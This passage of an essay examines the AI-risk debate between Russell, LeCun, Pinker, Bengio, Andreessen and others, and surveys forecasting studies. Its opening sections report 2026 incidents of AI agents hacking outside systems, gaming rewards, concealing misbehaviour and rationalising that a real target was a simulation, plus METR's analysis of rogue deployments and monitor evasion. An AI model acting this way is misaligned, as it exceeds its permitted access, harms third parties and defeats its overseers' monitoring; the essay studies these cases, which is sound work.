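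Anthropic's three incidents were less clear-cut. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the internet open. Claude therefore began by treating real organisations as part of the exercise, and it got in by basic techniques. Three models then diverged:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in its notes that it had reached a real system and went on.
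- Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents could not establish this. In July it described the affair as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

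### Who was at fault?

Bengio called the Hugging Face break-in a "wake-up call" about systems that cheat and deceive to pursue unintended goals. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected to blaming the software. In her view, a system that deceives people in testing is evidence of how its developer handled precautions, not of "an emergent will by the software" (reported in The Indian Express, *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*). Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told CBS News that "engineers can make mistakes sometimes" (*CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*).

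Both make the machine sound less alarming, but only by giving up the designer version. If the software had no will of its own, people at one of the world's leading AI companies gave it a bad incentive and too little containment. Dignum says as much when she calls such incidents a foreseeable result of underinvestment in containment and testing.

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims for language models, gave the most balanced sceptical reading in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He stressed that OpenAI had switched off guardrails that might have prevented the attack, and that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had not set itself a goal or tried to take over anything. He also suspected the company of enjoying the drama. But he thought the guardrails would probably prove permeable, as all others had, and that the incident ought to be a wake-up call.

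### Found, fixed and followed by pauses

LeCun predicted in 2019 that engineers would make mistakes, notice them and correct them, and much of the record fits that prediction. Nobody died in any of these incidents, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The company quarantined the model responsible and paused reward-based training of its latest models intended for release. When it reported in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of its strongest models' reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or reward-based training. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

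Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble, and later paused its riskier training for several weeks. It had also acted before anything went wrong outside the company. In February it discarded three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks as faulty.

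An experiment by Anthropic suggests that such work matters. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the public models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. As Russell would expect, a bad objective produced a dangerous machine, but careful engineering greatly reduced the danger, which is what LeCun would expect.

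The corrections were not always prompt. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use the forbidden channel and gain internet access it should not have had. Leaders who dealt with a related failure in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Staff closed off one route after the July failure, but by 8 July the agents had found others, much as the coffee robot locked the kitchen door once its designers had penalised a direct attack. OpenAI connected its own models to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

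Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company discovered them in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two victims it could initially reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic also admits that by spring it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. This can happen even to capable engineers when there are many tasks, the schedule is tight and a few reasonable-looking decisions turn out badly.

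The premise that competent developers do not run powerful systems with bad objectives or missing safeguards is therefore false. LeCun's more careful claim, that they can correct such mistakes before the damage is irreparable, has held in every case so far. But in these cases the developers had weeks or months to notice the mistakes, and the systems did limited harm in the meantime.

### From these systems to stronger ones

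METR drew some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct. The model's cheating was fairly overt, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it concealing misbehaviour, so METR thought the company would probably also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. Better behaviour from a future model could worry METR more, because it might mean that the model had learned to evade detection rather than that developers had fixed the problem.

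Suppose that testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has dangerous aims which it would try to hide, and that a harmless model passes their tests 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model is clumsy and passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass is very informative:

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.012

The testers' estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if a dangerous model is skilled enough to pass 99 per cent of the time, the estimate after the test is about 10.4 per cent, and the testers have learned almost nothing. These numbers are made up, and nothing in the 2026 incidents shows that a stronger model would have aims worth hiding. The example does show why we can't simply assume that skilled systems will be corrected because many clumsy ones have been.

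Present systems also have limited ability to resist correction, which matters to the existential argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that AI agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down. The successful corrections so far have therefore involved systems that could have done little to prevent them. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it also warned that ordinary pre-release tests cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading their monitors, because establishing this would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

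## The same charge made against the sceptics

In his 2019 argument with Russell, Yann LeCun was sure that a guardian machine would defeat a rogue AI "every time". He seems to assume that AI will be excellent at protecting people and much worse at harming them, though he accuses his opponents of a similarly lopsided assumption.

The mirror charge is the capability-asymmetry charge turned on sceptics. It accuses them of assuming that AI can deliver great benefits or protection but cannot do great harm. It takes several forms:

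- AI will cure diseases, yet it can't be dangerous.
- Protective AI will work reliably, yet hostile AI won't.
- AI is too weak to threaten anyone, and if it became strong it would also be wise.

The charge is fair only if a sceptic credits AI with an ability when predicting benefits and denies it the same ability when assessing dangers. A sceptic who expects both the benefits and the dangers to be modest is consistent, as is one who expects them to come from different kinds of machine. Even when the charge succeeds, it shows only that the sceptic must revise one of the two predictions, and they may prefer to revise the one about benefits.

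### Guardian machines

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun was confident because, in his view, "specialized machines always beat general ones". Tony Zador presumed that his own protector robots would be at least as well armed as the robot fetching the coffee.

Specialisation is an advantage when the job is narrow, as in chess. But a superintelligent machine could choose between attacking computer networks, hiring people and persuading its guards, and a guardian that understands only networks would miss the other two. To anticipate all of these, a guardian would need to be about as general as its opponent, and then LeCun's reason for expecting it to win would no longer apply. He could answer that switching a machine off is simpler than anything the machine is likely to attempt, which is true if the guardian notices in time and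 can still reach the switch.

Russell called Zador's proposal "frankly terrifying" and said that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took him to mean that guardians could have bad objectives too, and would be armed. LeCun replied that the guardians would resemble police more than soldiers, with authority over AI systems and none over people. That role is what the guardians ought to do, but whether they would keep to it depends on their own objectives, which engineers would have to get right.

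LeCun meant the guardian as a last resort for the unlikely case that ordinary safeguards failed, so it would act only after engineers had already made a serious mistake with another machine. Suppose they get a machine's objective dangerously wrong one time in 100. If the guardian's faults are independent of the first machine's, both will be faulty one time in 10,000. But if half of the first machine's dangerous faults come from something the two share, such as a training method, both will be faulty about one time in 200. These invented figures show why a second machine adds much less protection when the same people build it in the same way.

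Bengio objected to letting one AI set another's objective because learned judges tend to be biased, and this objection applies to guardians too. Besides the discriminator, he cited actor-critic learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another part, the critic, estimates how well things will go. Researchers subtract the critic's estimate from the reward the system actually receives, which makes learning less erratic, rather than using the estimate as the objective. If two actions earn 7 and 4 and the critic expected 5, the actions score +2 and −1. If the critic had wrongly expected 6, they would score +1 and −2, and the better action would still be ahead by 3. The critic's mistake does little damage because the reward comes from elsewhere. If a guardian set another machine's objective, there would be no separate reward to correct the guardian's mistakes, so the other machine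 would learn them.

Guardian systems can still be useful. Defenders may have more machines and computing power, and an imperfect guard is often better than none. But the mirror charge succeeds against LeCun's claim that protective AI would win "every time", because his argument includes no reason to expect it to be so much more reliable than the AI it guards against.

### Does worrying about AI mean opposing medicine?

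In the 2020 Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell said that Mark Zuckerberg, Oren Etzioni and others had argued that anyone who is against AI is against better medical decisions and safer cars. He called this argument ridiculous. He said that a nuclear engineer who worries about a meltdown is not against electricity, and that if AI had no benefits, nobody would be investing in it and there would be nothing to discuss.

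Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, did say almost exactly this. During a live broadcast from his garden on 23 July 2017, a viewer asked him about Elon Musk's fears (The Next Web, 2017). He replied that "if you're arguing against AI then you're arguing against safer cars", and against better diagnosis for the sick. Fox News also quotes him as saying he did not see how people could do so "in good conscience". But the fuller quotation from the World Economic Forum (2017) shows that he was criticising people who wanted to slow AI down. He had just said that developers needed to be careful about what they built and how people would use it.

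Etzioni (2016), who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was much milder. He wrote that predictions of doom "often fail to consider the potential benefits" of AI, such as preventing medical errors, but he did not accuse anyone of opposing medicine. He listed the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI, and denied only that the evidence showed superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, fairly objected that he had argued about surveys of expert opinion and ignored the explanation that gave Nick Bostrom's book its influence.

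The same charge doesn't fit either man well, because reading scans and driving cars are narrow tasks that don't require a machine that could overpower humanity.

Russell's answer rebuts the accusation that worried people are against AI, but it doesn't address Zuckerberg's complaint about delay. An engineer who keeps a reactor closed for safety checks does deprive people of electricity. Pinker mentioned in the same conversation that traffic accidents kill 1.25 million people a year. If self-driving cars would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 625,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved by the delay would equal the number lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 12,800. Pinker distrusts such calculations when the probabilities are tiny. The better answer to Zuckerberg is that developers could hold back a general-purpose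 agent without delaying self-driving cars.

Russell and Pinker both used nuclear power as a warning but drew opposite lessons from it. Russell thought that the industry had paid too little attention to the risks, and that Chernobyl had then crippled it and deprived people of its benefits. Pinker thought that vivid accidents had caused an irrational fear. Three Mile Island killed no one, he said, and the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation. The real catastrophe, in his view, was that other countries had not followed France in building reactors, which would have helped with climate change. If the public does overreact as badly as Pinker believes, that supports Russell, because developers then have even more reason to prevent a first accident. It also supports Pinker's point that people should be careful about how they describe accidents that haven't happened.

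### Pinker's complexity argument

Pinker made a subtler argument in reply to Russell, who had said that nobody could foresee all the ways a powerful machine might go wrong, because that would mean simulating the whole world. Pinker said the world's complexity would defeat the machine too. It could not predict the chaotic reactions of human beings, and it could not know everything about the physical universe without doing experiments, "at a rate determined by the physical world". He complained that in the scenarios its powers to outsmart us and improve itself still always "work flawlessly".

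Russell agreed that it was nonsense to imagine a machine that knew a hundred years in advance what someone would be saying at a particular millisecond. But he denied that this ruled out machines whose actions could have serious consequences for the whole world.

Complexity hinders the designers more than the machine, because they have to deal with every dangerous plan and it needs only one that works. A Go program wins even though nobody can foresee all its moves. But a long plan works only if each step does. If a takeover needed twenty steps and each had a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. A machine that could adjust its plan along the way would do better, though people could also notice the failures and respond. Pinker's argument therefore suggests that a flawless takeover is very unlikely, but it is less effective against a clumsy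 one that still does enormous damage.

The need for experiments limits how fast a machine can learn. This is a strong objection to stories in which a machine becomes all-powerful over a weekend, but it doesn't obviously limit what a machine could learn over several years while people were relying on it.

The mirror charge fails against Pinker, who took a consistently low view of AI's capabilities. He described its likely benefits as "stupendous", but his examples were picking fruit, mining coal, making beds, lifting elderly people and avoiding accidents. He was as doubtful about grander promises as about grander dangers. He asked how anyone would train a system to cure cancer when there are not 60 million similar diseases with known cures for it to learn from. He also said that in many discussions one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and the sentence would read the same.

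A consistent view can still be wrong about what machines will be able to do. Pinker complained in 2020 that a digital assistant asked for fast food restaurants other than McDonald's would list the nearest McDonald's. Language models could soon handle such requests. His argument that people's reactions are too chaotic for a machine to predict also fits badly with his confidence in testing, because the machine's testers could not predict those reactions either.

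### Marc Andreessen's infinitely compassionate code

The charge fits the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen better. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful". Andreessen thinks AI will let people take on challenges as large as "curing all diseases" and travelling to the stars, and will advise generals so well that wars kill far fewer people. He then dismisses the fear that AI might decide to kill everyone as a category error. He writes that AI is mathematics and code, that it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

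The writer Alan Jacobs published an annotated copy of the essay, in which he called this a "bait-and-switch". He noted that Andreessen gives AI human virtues when describing its benefits but treats it as mere code when somebody mentions its dangers. He predicted that Andreessen would never explain in the essay how AI could be perfectly virtuous and never vicious. He also noted that Andreessen treats "helpful" as a perfectly clear idea but asks "Whose human values?" when other people want to align AI with them. Jacobs was objecting only to the reasoning, since he himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

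Andreessen could reply that a tutor is "patient" because it never gets tired, and that "compassionate" describes how it treats a child, not what it feels. He would then be crediting AI with abilities while denying it desires, which is coherent. But the lack of desires would give little reassurance, since Russell's coffee robot had no feelings either and still disabled the human. Andreessen's tutor is supposed to help children "maximize their potential", so it would have to choose actions for their results, and code that can do this for a good result can also do it for a badly chosen one.

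He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he regards Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk. He proposes using AI for defence, because the capabilities that make it dangerous when misused also make it powerful when used well. This is more even-handed than LeCun's guardian, because it gives both sides the same technology. It still doesn't justify his certainty that the world will be much safer, since a defender has to protect every entrance to a network and an attacker needs only one.

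The toaster comparison is hardest to reconcile with his prediction that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world", which he makes while arguing against restrictions on what AI may say. A fault in such a system could affect everything it controlled, whether or not the system was alive.

Andreessen's more recent comments apply the same standard to hopes and fears. According to *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a podcast summary from his investment firm, a16z, he thinks utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, given the messy reality of eight billion people. This is close to Pinker's complexity argument, except that Andreessen expects the benefits to be slowed as well.

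### Too weak, or else too wise

Melanie Mitchell has argued both that superintelligence is a long way off and that a superintelligent machine would have common sense. The two claims are consistent, because she thinks a weak machine couldn't do the damage people fear and a superintelligent one would have the sense not to.

The two cases may not cover every machine. Mitchell is right that there is no dangerous period if machines acquire good judgement before they become able to overpower people. If the power comes first, machines in between will be able to do the damage but lack the judgement to refrain. Her theory that general intelligence and common sense develop together is a reason to expect no such gap, but it is only a theory. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had the skill for a serious intrusion but poor judgement about whether to attempt it. They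 were nowhere near able to overpower humanity, so they are evidence of a gap only at a much lower level of ability.

LeCun's 2019 objection that AI systems were not yet autonomous relied on their weakness in a different way. He acknowledged that machines could already invent new strategies in games and simple simulations. Because his objection described the technology of the time, it becomes weaker as the technology improves.

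### An AI that runs drug research

The sceptics' best defence is that narrow tools can bring benefits, whereas taking over the world would require general agency, the ability to pursue aims across many kinds of situation. Pinker wanted "tools that solve specific problems". In a related point, Andreessen presented AI more as a way of augmenting people's thinking than of replacing them in a 2026 conversation, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*.

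The defence works for much of medicine. A program that predicts which molecules will stick to a protein can give chemists a list, leaving them to decide what to make and doctors to decide whom to treat. Somebody might misuse the list to look for poisons, but the program has no plans of its own and nothing to gain from staying switched on, so a sceptic can expect great things of it without being inconsistent.

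Suppose that an AI runs the whole research programme unaided. Over years, it would have to choose a disease, spend money, hire laboratories, persuade patients to join trials and officials to approve them, and work around setbacks. These tasks require general abilities, and if the AI's objective is to finish the drug, being switched off halfway would prevent that. The narrow-tools defence does not apply to such a system, so anyone who promises cures from it cannot also say that AI will never have the sort of agency the risk argument describes.

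It doesn't follow that the machine could take over the world. The director of a drug company has all these abilities too, but officials can still refuse approval, laboratories can cancel contracts and a bank can freeze the accounts. To escape control, the machine would have to beat people trying to stop it, which is much harder than running trials with their cooperation.

How much a sceptic loses by settling for tools depends on how much of the benefit comes from removing people. Russell thinks a great deal of it does. He told Pinker that some African countries have less than $10 per person a year to spend on health, and that services such as training a neurosurgeon could become almost free "if you take out the humans". Benefits on that scale would require machines to do most of the work.

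For new drugs, Pinker's point about experiments suggests a smaller loss from keeping people in charge. Suppose a drug takes ten years, with eight spent on laboratory work and trials that nobody can hurry, and two on human decisions. The drug would take nine years if good tools halved the time people need, and eight if the machine made every decision instantly. A company could therefore keep a person in charge of every purchase and every trial and finish one year later, though a company racing a rival to market might not be willing to wait.

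## Who changed position, and for what reason

Of the best-known people in this dispute, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton changed their minds most, and both became more worried in 2023. Steven Pinker, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell still rejected the argument, and Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark still defended it.

A person can become more worried about AI without changing their mind about the capability-asymmetry charge. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of very powerful AI within twenty years, and a 5 per cent chance that engineers will fail to control it if it comes. They then put the risk of uncontrolled AI at 0.5 per cent. If they raise the first figure to 90 per cent, the risk rises to 4.5 per cent, even though their confidence in engineers hasn't changed.

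| | Earlier view | Later view | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 2019: people will probably be able to handle misalignment | 2026: current training produces hidden goals, but another design could be safe | Timing first, then his view of the engineering |
| Hinton | Before 2023: human-level AI is 50 or 100 years away (LeCun's account) | 2025: a machine cleverer than people must be made to care about them | Mainly timing |
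| LeCun | 2016: a takeover would require many stupid mistakes | 2025: built-in objectives and guardrails will keep AI safe | How much engineering he thinks safety needs |
| Russell | 2017: a fixed goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself | 2021: giving a machine a fixed objective repeats King Midas's mistake | Very little |
| Pinker | 2018: the scenarios are self-refuting | 2022: the standard scenario is preposterous | Very little, despite a concession in 2020 |
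| Mitchell | 2019: general intelligence brings common sense | 2023: the same, and current systems want nothing | Emphasis |
| Zador | 2019: killing people is almost never a robot's best plan | 2019: alignment is important and unsolved | He qualified his view within one thread |
| Tegmark | Before 2023: people could lose control of much cleverer AI | 2023: companies have abandoned the obvious precautions | His view of the builders |

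### Bengio and Hinton

Bengio had heard Russell's answer to the charge years before he became alarmed. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he praised Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain what people want. But he wrote that superintelligent machines were "not for tomorrow", and that researchers had intellectual tools that might or might not lead to solutions.

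Bengio had read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he wrote that he had understood the book's argument about misalignment intellectually but had gone on believing that AI research was on a good course. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He had also thought it was difficult to design safety mechanisms for machines nobody could yet describe, a reason LeCun gave in Toronto.

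None of these reasons is the capability-asymmetry charge. Bengio had not relied on the idea that a clever machine would understand its instructions, so refuting that idea could hardly have alarmed him. He had expected engineers to manage misalignment eventually, but he never called the opposite view absurd.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. Time describes his reaction as "visceral" and reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. GPT-4 then showed progress at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought neural networks lacked, although its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing, training and data. He told Griffiths that he had changed his mind because of recent advances that were "just due to scaling up computing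 and data size".

Bengio had spent more than two years working on how to train networks to reason deliberately. If larger versions of existing systems could already do some of this without any new idea, the rest might not take long. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

Bengio changed his mind about how soon powerful AI would arrive, but Russell's argument probably still mattered. Someone who agreed with LeCun that engineers would build in safeguards could have welcomed the shorter timeline, but Bengio already understood why those safeguards might fail. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which is relevant to the designer version of the charge. He did not credit any particular reply with persuading him. Much of his new worry was about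 misuse, to which the charge doesn't apply. He had realised that people could cheaply retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes, or turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet.

By January 2026 he had changed position again, telling Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to model what is true without pursuing goals in the world. It would first serve as a guardrail on other systems and later as a basis for safer agents.

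Bengio became more optimistic but did not return to his 2019 view. He told the World Economic Forum that AI systems already have goals "that we did not put in" and that go against people's instructions. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of an April 2026 interview, reports his view that current training inevitably produces such hidden goals and that developers can't reliably patch them. Like LeCun in 2023, Bengio was encouraged by an unfinished design of his own, but he expects AI to go wrong unless developers change how they build it. Critics of his design, Scientist AI, doubt that it would work so well in practice and fear it may come too late to matter.

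Hinton's change of position also seems to have begun with a shorter estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. LeCun, an old friend who opposes him in this debate, told Griffiths that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" in the spring of 2023. By LeCun's account, Hinton had thought human-level AI might be 50 or 100 years away, but now thought it was perhaps 20, and so had started to consider consequences that had not worried him before.

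In a lecture at Cambridge that May, Bengio heard Hinton argue that machines working on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass it, because digital computers can copy what they learn to one another. Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits per second, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection carries about 26 million times as much. This difference is a reason to expect superhuman AI soon after human-level AI, but it doesn't show what goals such a machine would have. Hinton took up that question in August 2025, when he said developers would have to build care for people into the machine.

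### LeCun, Mitchell and others who held their ground

LeCun watched the same advances as Bengio but did not draw the same conclusion. He told Griffiths that researchers had seen the important progress two or three years before the public did, and that it was "not particularly surprising". Tegmark thought LeCun had shortened his timelines a bit, and Bengio listed him among those who thought AI smarter than people could come in just a few years. In his own interview, LeCun gave no date and said only that machines would not take over and improve themselves "anytime soon". If Tegmark and Bengio were right about him, LeCun came to expect powerful AI sooner, as Bengio had, but did not become alarmed as Bengio did.

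LeCun continued to assume that engineers decide a machine's goals. He told Griffiths that only people with bad intentions have an incentive to build dangerous machines. When Griffiths asked what would make him concerned, he talked about Hinton's change of mind but didn't name anything that would change his own view. In 2025 he was still recommending that objectives and guardrails be built into the system. But he had come to expect this to be harder. In 2019 he had said that "simple terms in the objective" would prevent the behaviour Russell feared, and by 2023 he was calling safety a "difficult, arduous engineering project" that needed a new kind of AI.

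Mitchell distrusted the evidence that had impressed Bengio. She told Griffiths that people are built to see thought and purpose in anything that talks to them. As an example, she cited a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out programs, and lied to him. She looked into the story and found that a person had typed in every step and suggested hiring a worker, and that the model could not access the web. She also argued that language models lack the knowledge people get from living in the world because they learn only from text.

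If that is right, these models are far from the superintelligence in Russell's argument, and their fluency is no reason to revise her forecast. But it doesn't support her claim that a superintelligence would have common sense. She also held that modern society's many layers would protect it from a sudden shock, and that premise doesn't depend on the machine version of the charge.

Pinker conceded to Russell that AI researchers perhaps did need warning about single-minded machines, but this concession did not last in his published work. Two years later, writing to Aaronson, he again mocked the idea that anyone would build such a machine, and he still held that intelligence includes balancing several goals.

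Russell changed his position less than anyone else. He held throughout that the danger comes from fixed objectives, and in 2019 he proposed that machines should be "minimally invasive", leaving alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear. He told Pinker that extinction was not particularly plausible, but this was a judgment about likelihood, and he did not withdraw his argument.

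Tony Zador shifted his position slightly during the 2019 thread. He first called extermination an unlikely plan for a robot, then agreed that alignment was important and unsolved. He compared AI with earlier inventions whose effects had surprised people, such as books, which weakened our memories, and better food production, which contributed to obesity. He still called killer robots a distraction from more serious issues, though he allowed that they might be a metaphor for all the frightening things a new technology could do.

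Tegmark's change bears most directly on the designer version, and it came from how people responded to the risk rather than from any argument about machines. He told Griffiths that he had always found it obvious that people could lose control of a much cleverer AI, but he was surprised by how little anyone did about it. In a story in his book *Life 3.0*, a group uses AI to take over the world. The group works in secret because Tegmark could not imagine society letting companies announce that they were building superhuman AI. He also had not expected researchers to be so flippant. By June 2023 the heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, which had made him more hopeful.

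These statements are weak evidence of what the speakers believed. People defending a motion have reasons not to concede much, and news reports simplify what they say. A BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. He had described how hard it was for researchers to consider that their careers might have done harm, and in his August essay he wrote that he had been "looking the other way" himself. Mitchell suspected the opposite bias, that AI researchers like to believe their work could change the fate of humanity, and she noted that such claims are good marketing. Either bias might be real, but neither would explain the position of Pinker, whose reputation doesn't depend on AI.

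### What readers took from the 2019 thread

Alex Turner, who was then working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence, reviewed the thread when users of the forum LessWrong were choosing the best posts of 2019. He did not think people had significantly changed their minds or that the debate was particularly illuminating. He thought both sides should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the machine's surroundings and what people believe about its objective.

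For example, suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a machine choose among 99 others. If each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be the one its objective ranks highest, staying on is the best plan for 99 objectives out of 100. This argument is much more general than Russell's coffee robot example, which involves one objective and an off switch within the robot's reach. But LeCun could still object that engineers don't pick objectives at random. Turner later added a warning to his review that it treats the reward used in training as a specification of the machine's goal, which he had come to regard as a serious misconception.

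After reading the thread, one person who was already concerned about alignment understood why some experts were not worried. This reader wrote that the exchange had helped persuade them that most of the danger lies in subtle failures of alignment, since people would notice the obvious ones. They had accepted part of LeCun's case and dropped crude blunders from their argument. Rob Bensinger recommended the thread to newcomers and to people who wanted to know why the field disagreed about safety. Turner otherwise agreed but thought it might disorient newcomers.

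### Eight weeks of organised argument

Facebook comments and stage debates give people little time to think. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, therefore paid two groups to argue for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events. The other eleven were worried about AI and included safety researchers. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group in which both had to summarise the other's view.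 The median time spent on the project was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 hours for the worried participants.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other, but the sceptics' mean moved the other way. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them (a sixth increase only corrected a typing error). Six worried participants lowered theirs and none raised them. But the release of GPT-4, which had helped alarm Bengio, indirectly reassured three of those six, who cited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI after it. One went from 60 per cent to 30 partly for this reason.

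Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since each group could state the other's best arguments much as that group did, though some participants still complained of being misunderstood. Sceptics made the designer version of the charge in a mild form. One wrote that experts underrated "very good but not perfect guardrails". A worried participant replied, in effect, that the leading laboratories were reckless and not taking even straightforward precautions. The machine version hardly appeared, although one sceptic expected a superintelligence to be neutral or friendly partly because of its "inherent qualities".

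Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the matter. Among the most useful was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the middle pair of opponents, learning whether this had happened would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This is partly because a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1 per cent can therefore give at most a 10 per cent chance to ending up at 1 per cent, since that possibility alone contributes 0.1 per cent to the average.

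The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about when powerful AI would arrive than about what it would do. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed over how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent.

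Rosenberg and colleagues thought that basic differences in outlook explained part of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. If this is right, Russell's toy robot example was unlikely to persuade such sceptics, who would want to see a real system behave dangerously.

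The institute had chosen these 22 people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through an earlier forecasting tournament. A less committed group might have moved further. Scientists who test their theories with a rival don't often abandon them either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of those asked reported some change of belief, 24 per cent none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

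### An audience at Harvard

Newcomers may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then put objections to him. Unlike the Munk vote, the survey matched each person's answers from before and after the event.

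Of the 89 people they matched, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show a tendency among experts, but the result fits the behaviour of the public debaters, who had all heard the main arguments before they met.

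The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They also heard about an hour of talk, objections and questions. In one objection, close to the machine version of the charge, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals and values better. Kestin and Soares suggest that this question may have meant more to the experts than to the rest of the audience, but the survey did not ask anyone what had changed their mind. To measure the effect of a single reply, researchers would have to present the charge to two similar groups, give the reply to only one, and compare their answers.
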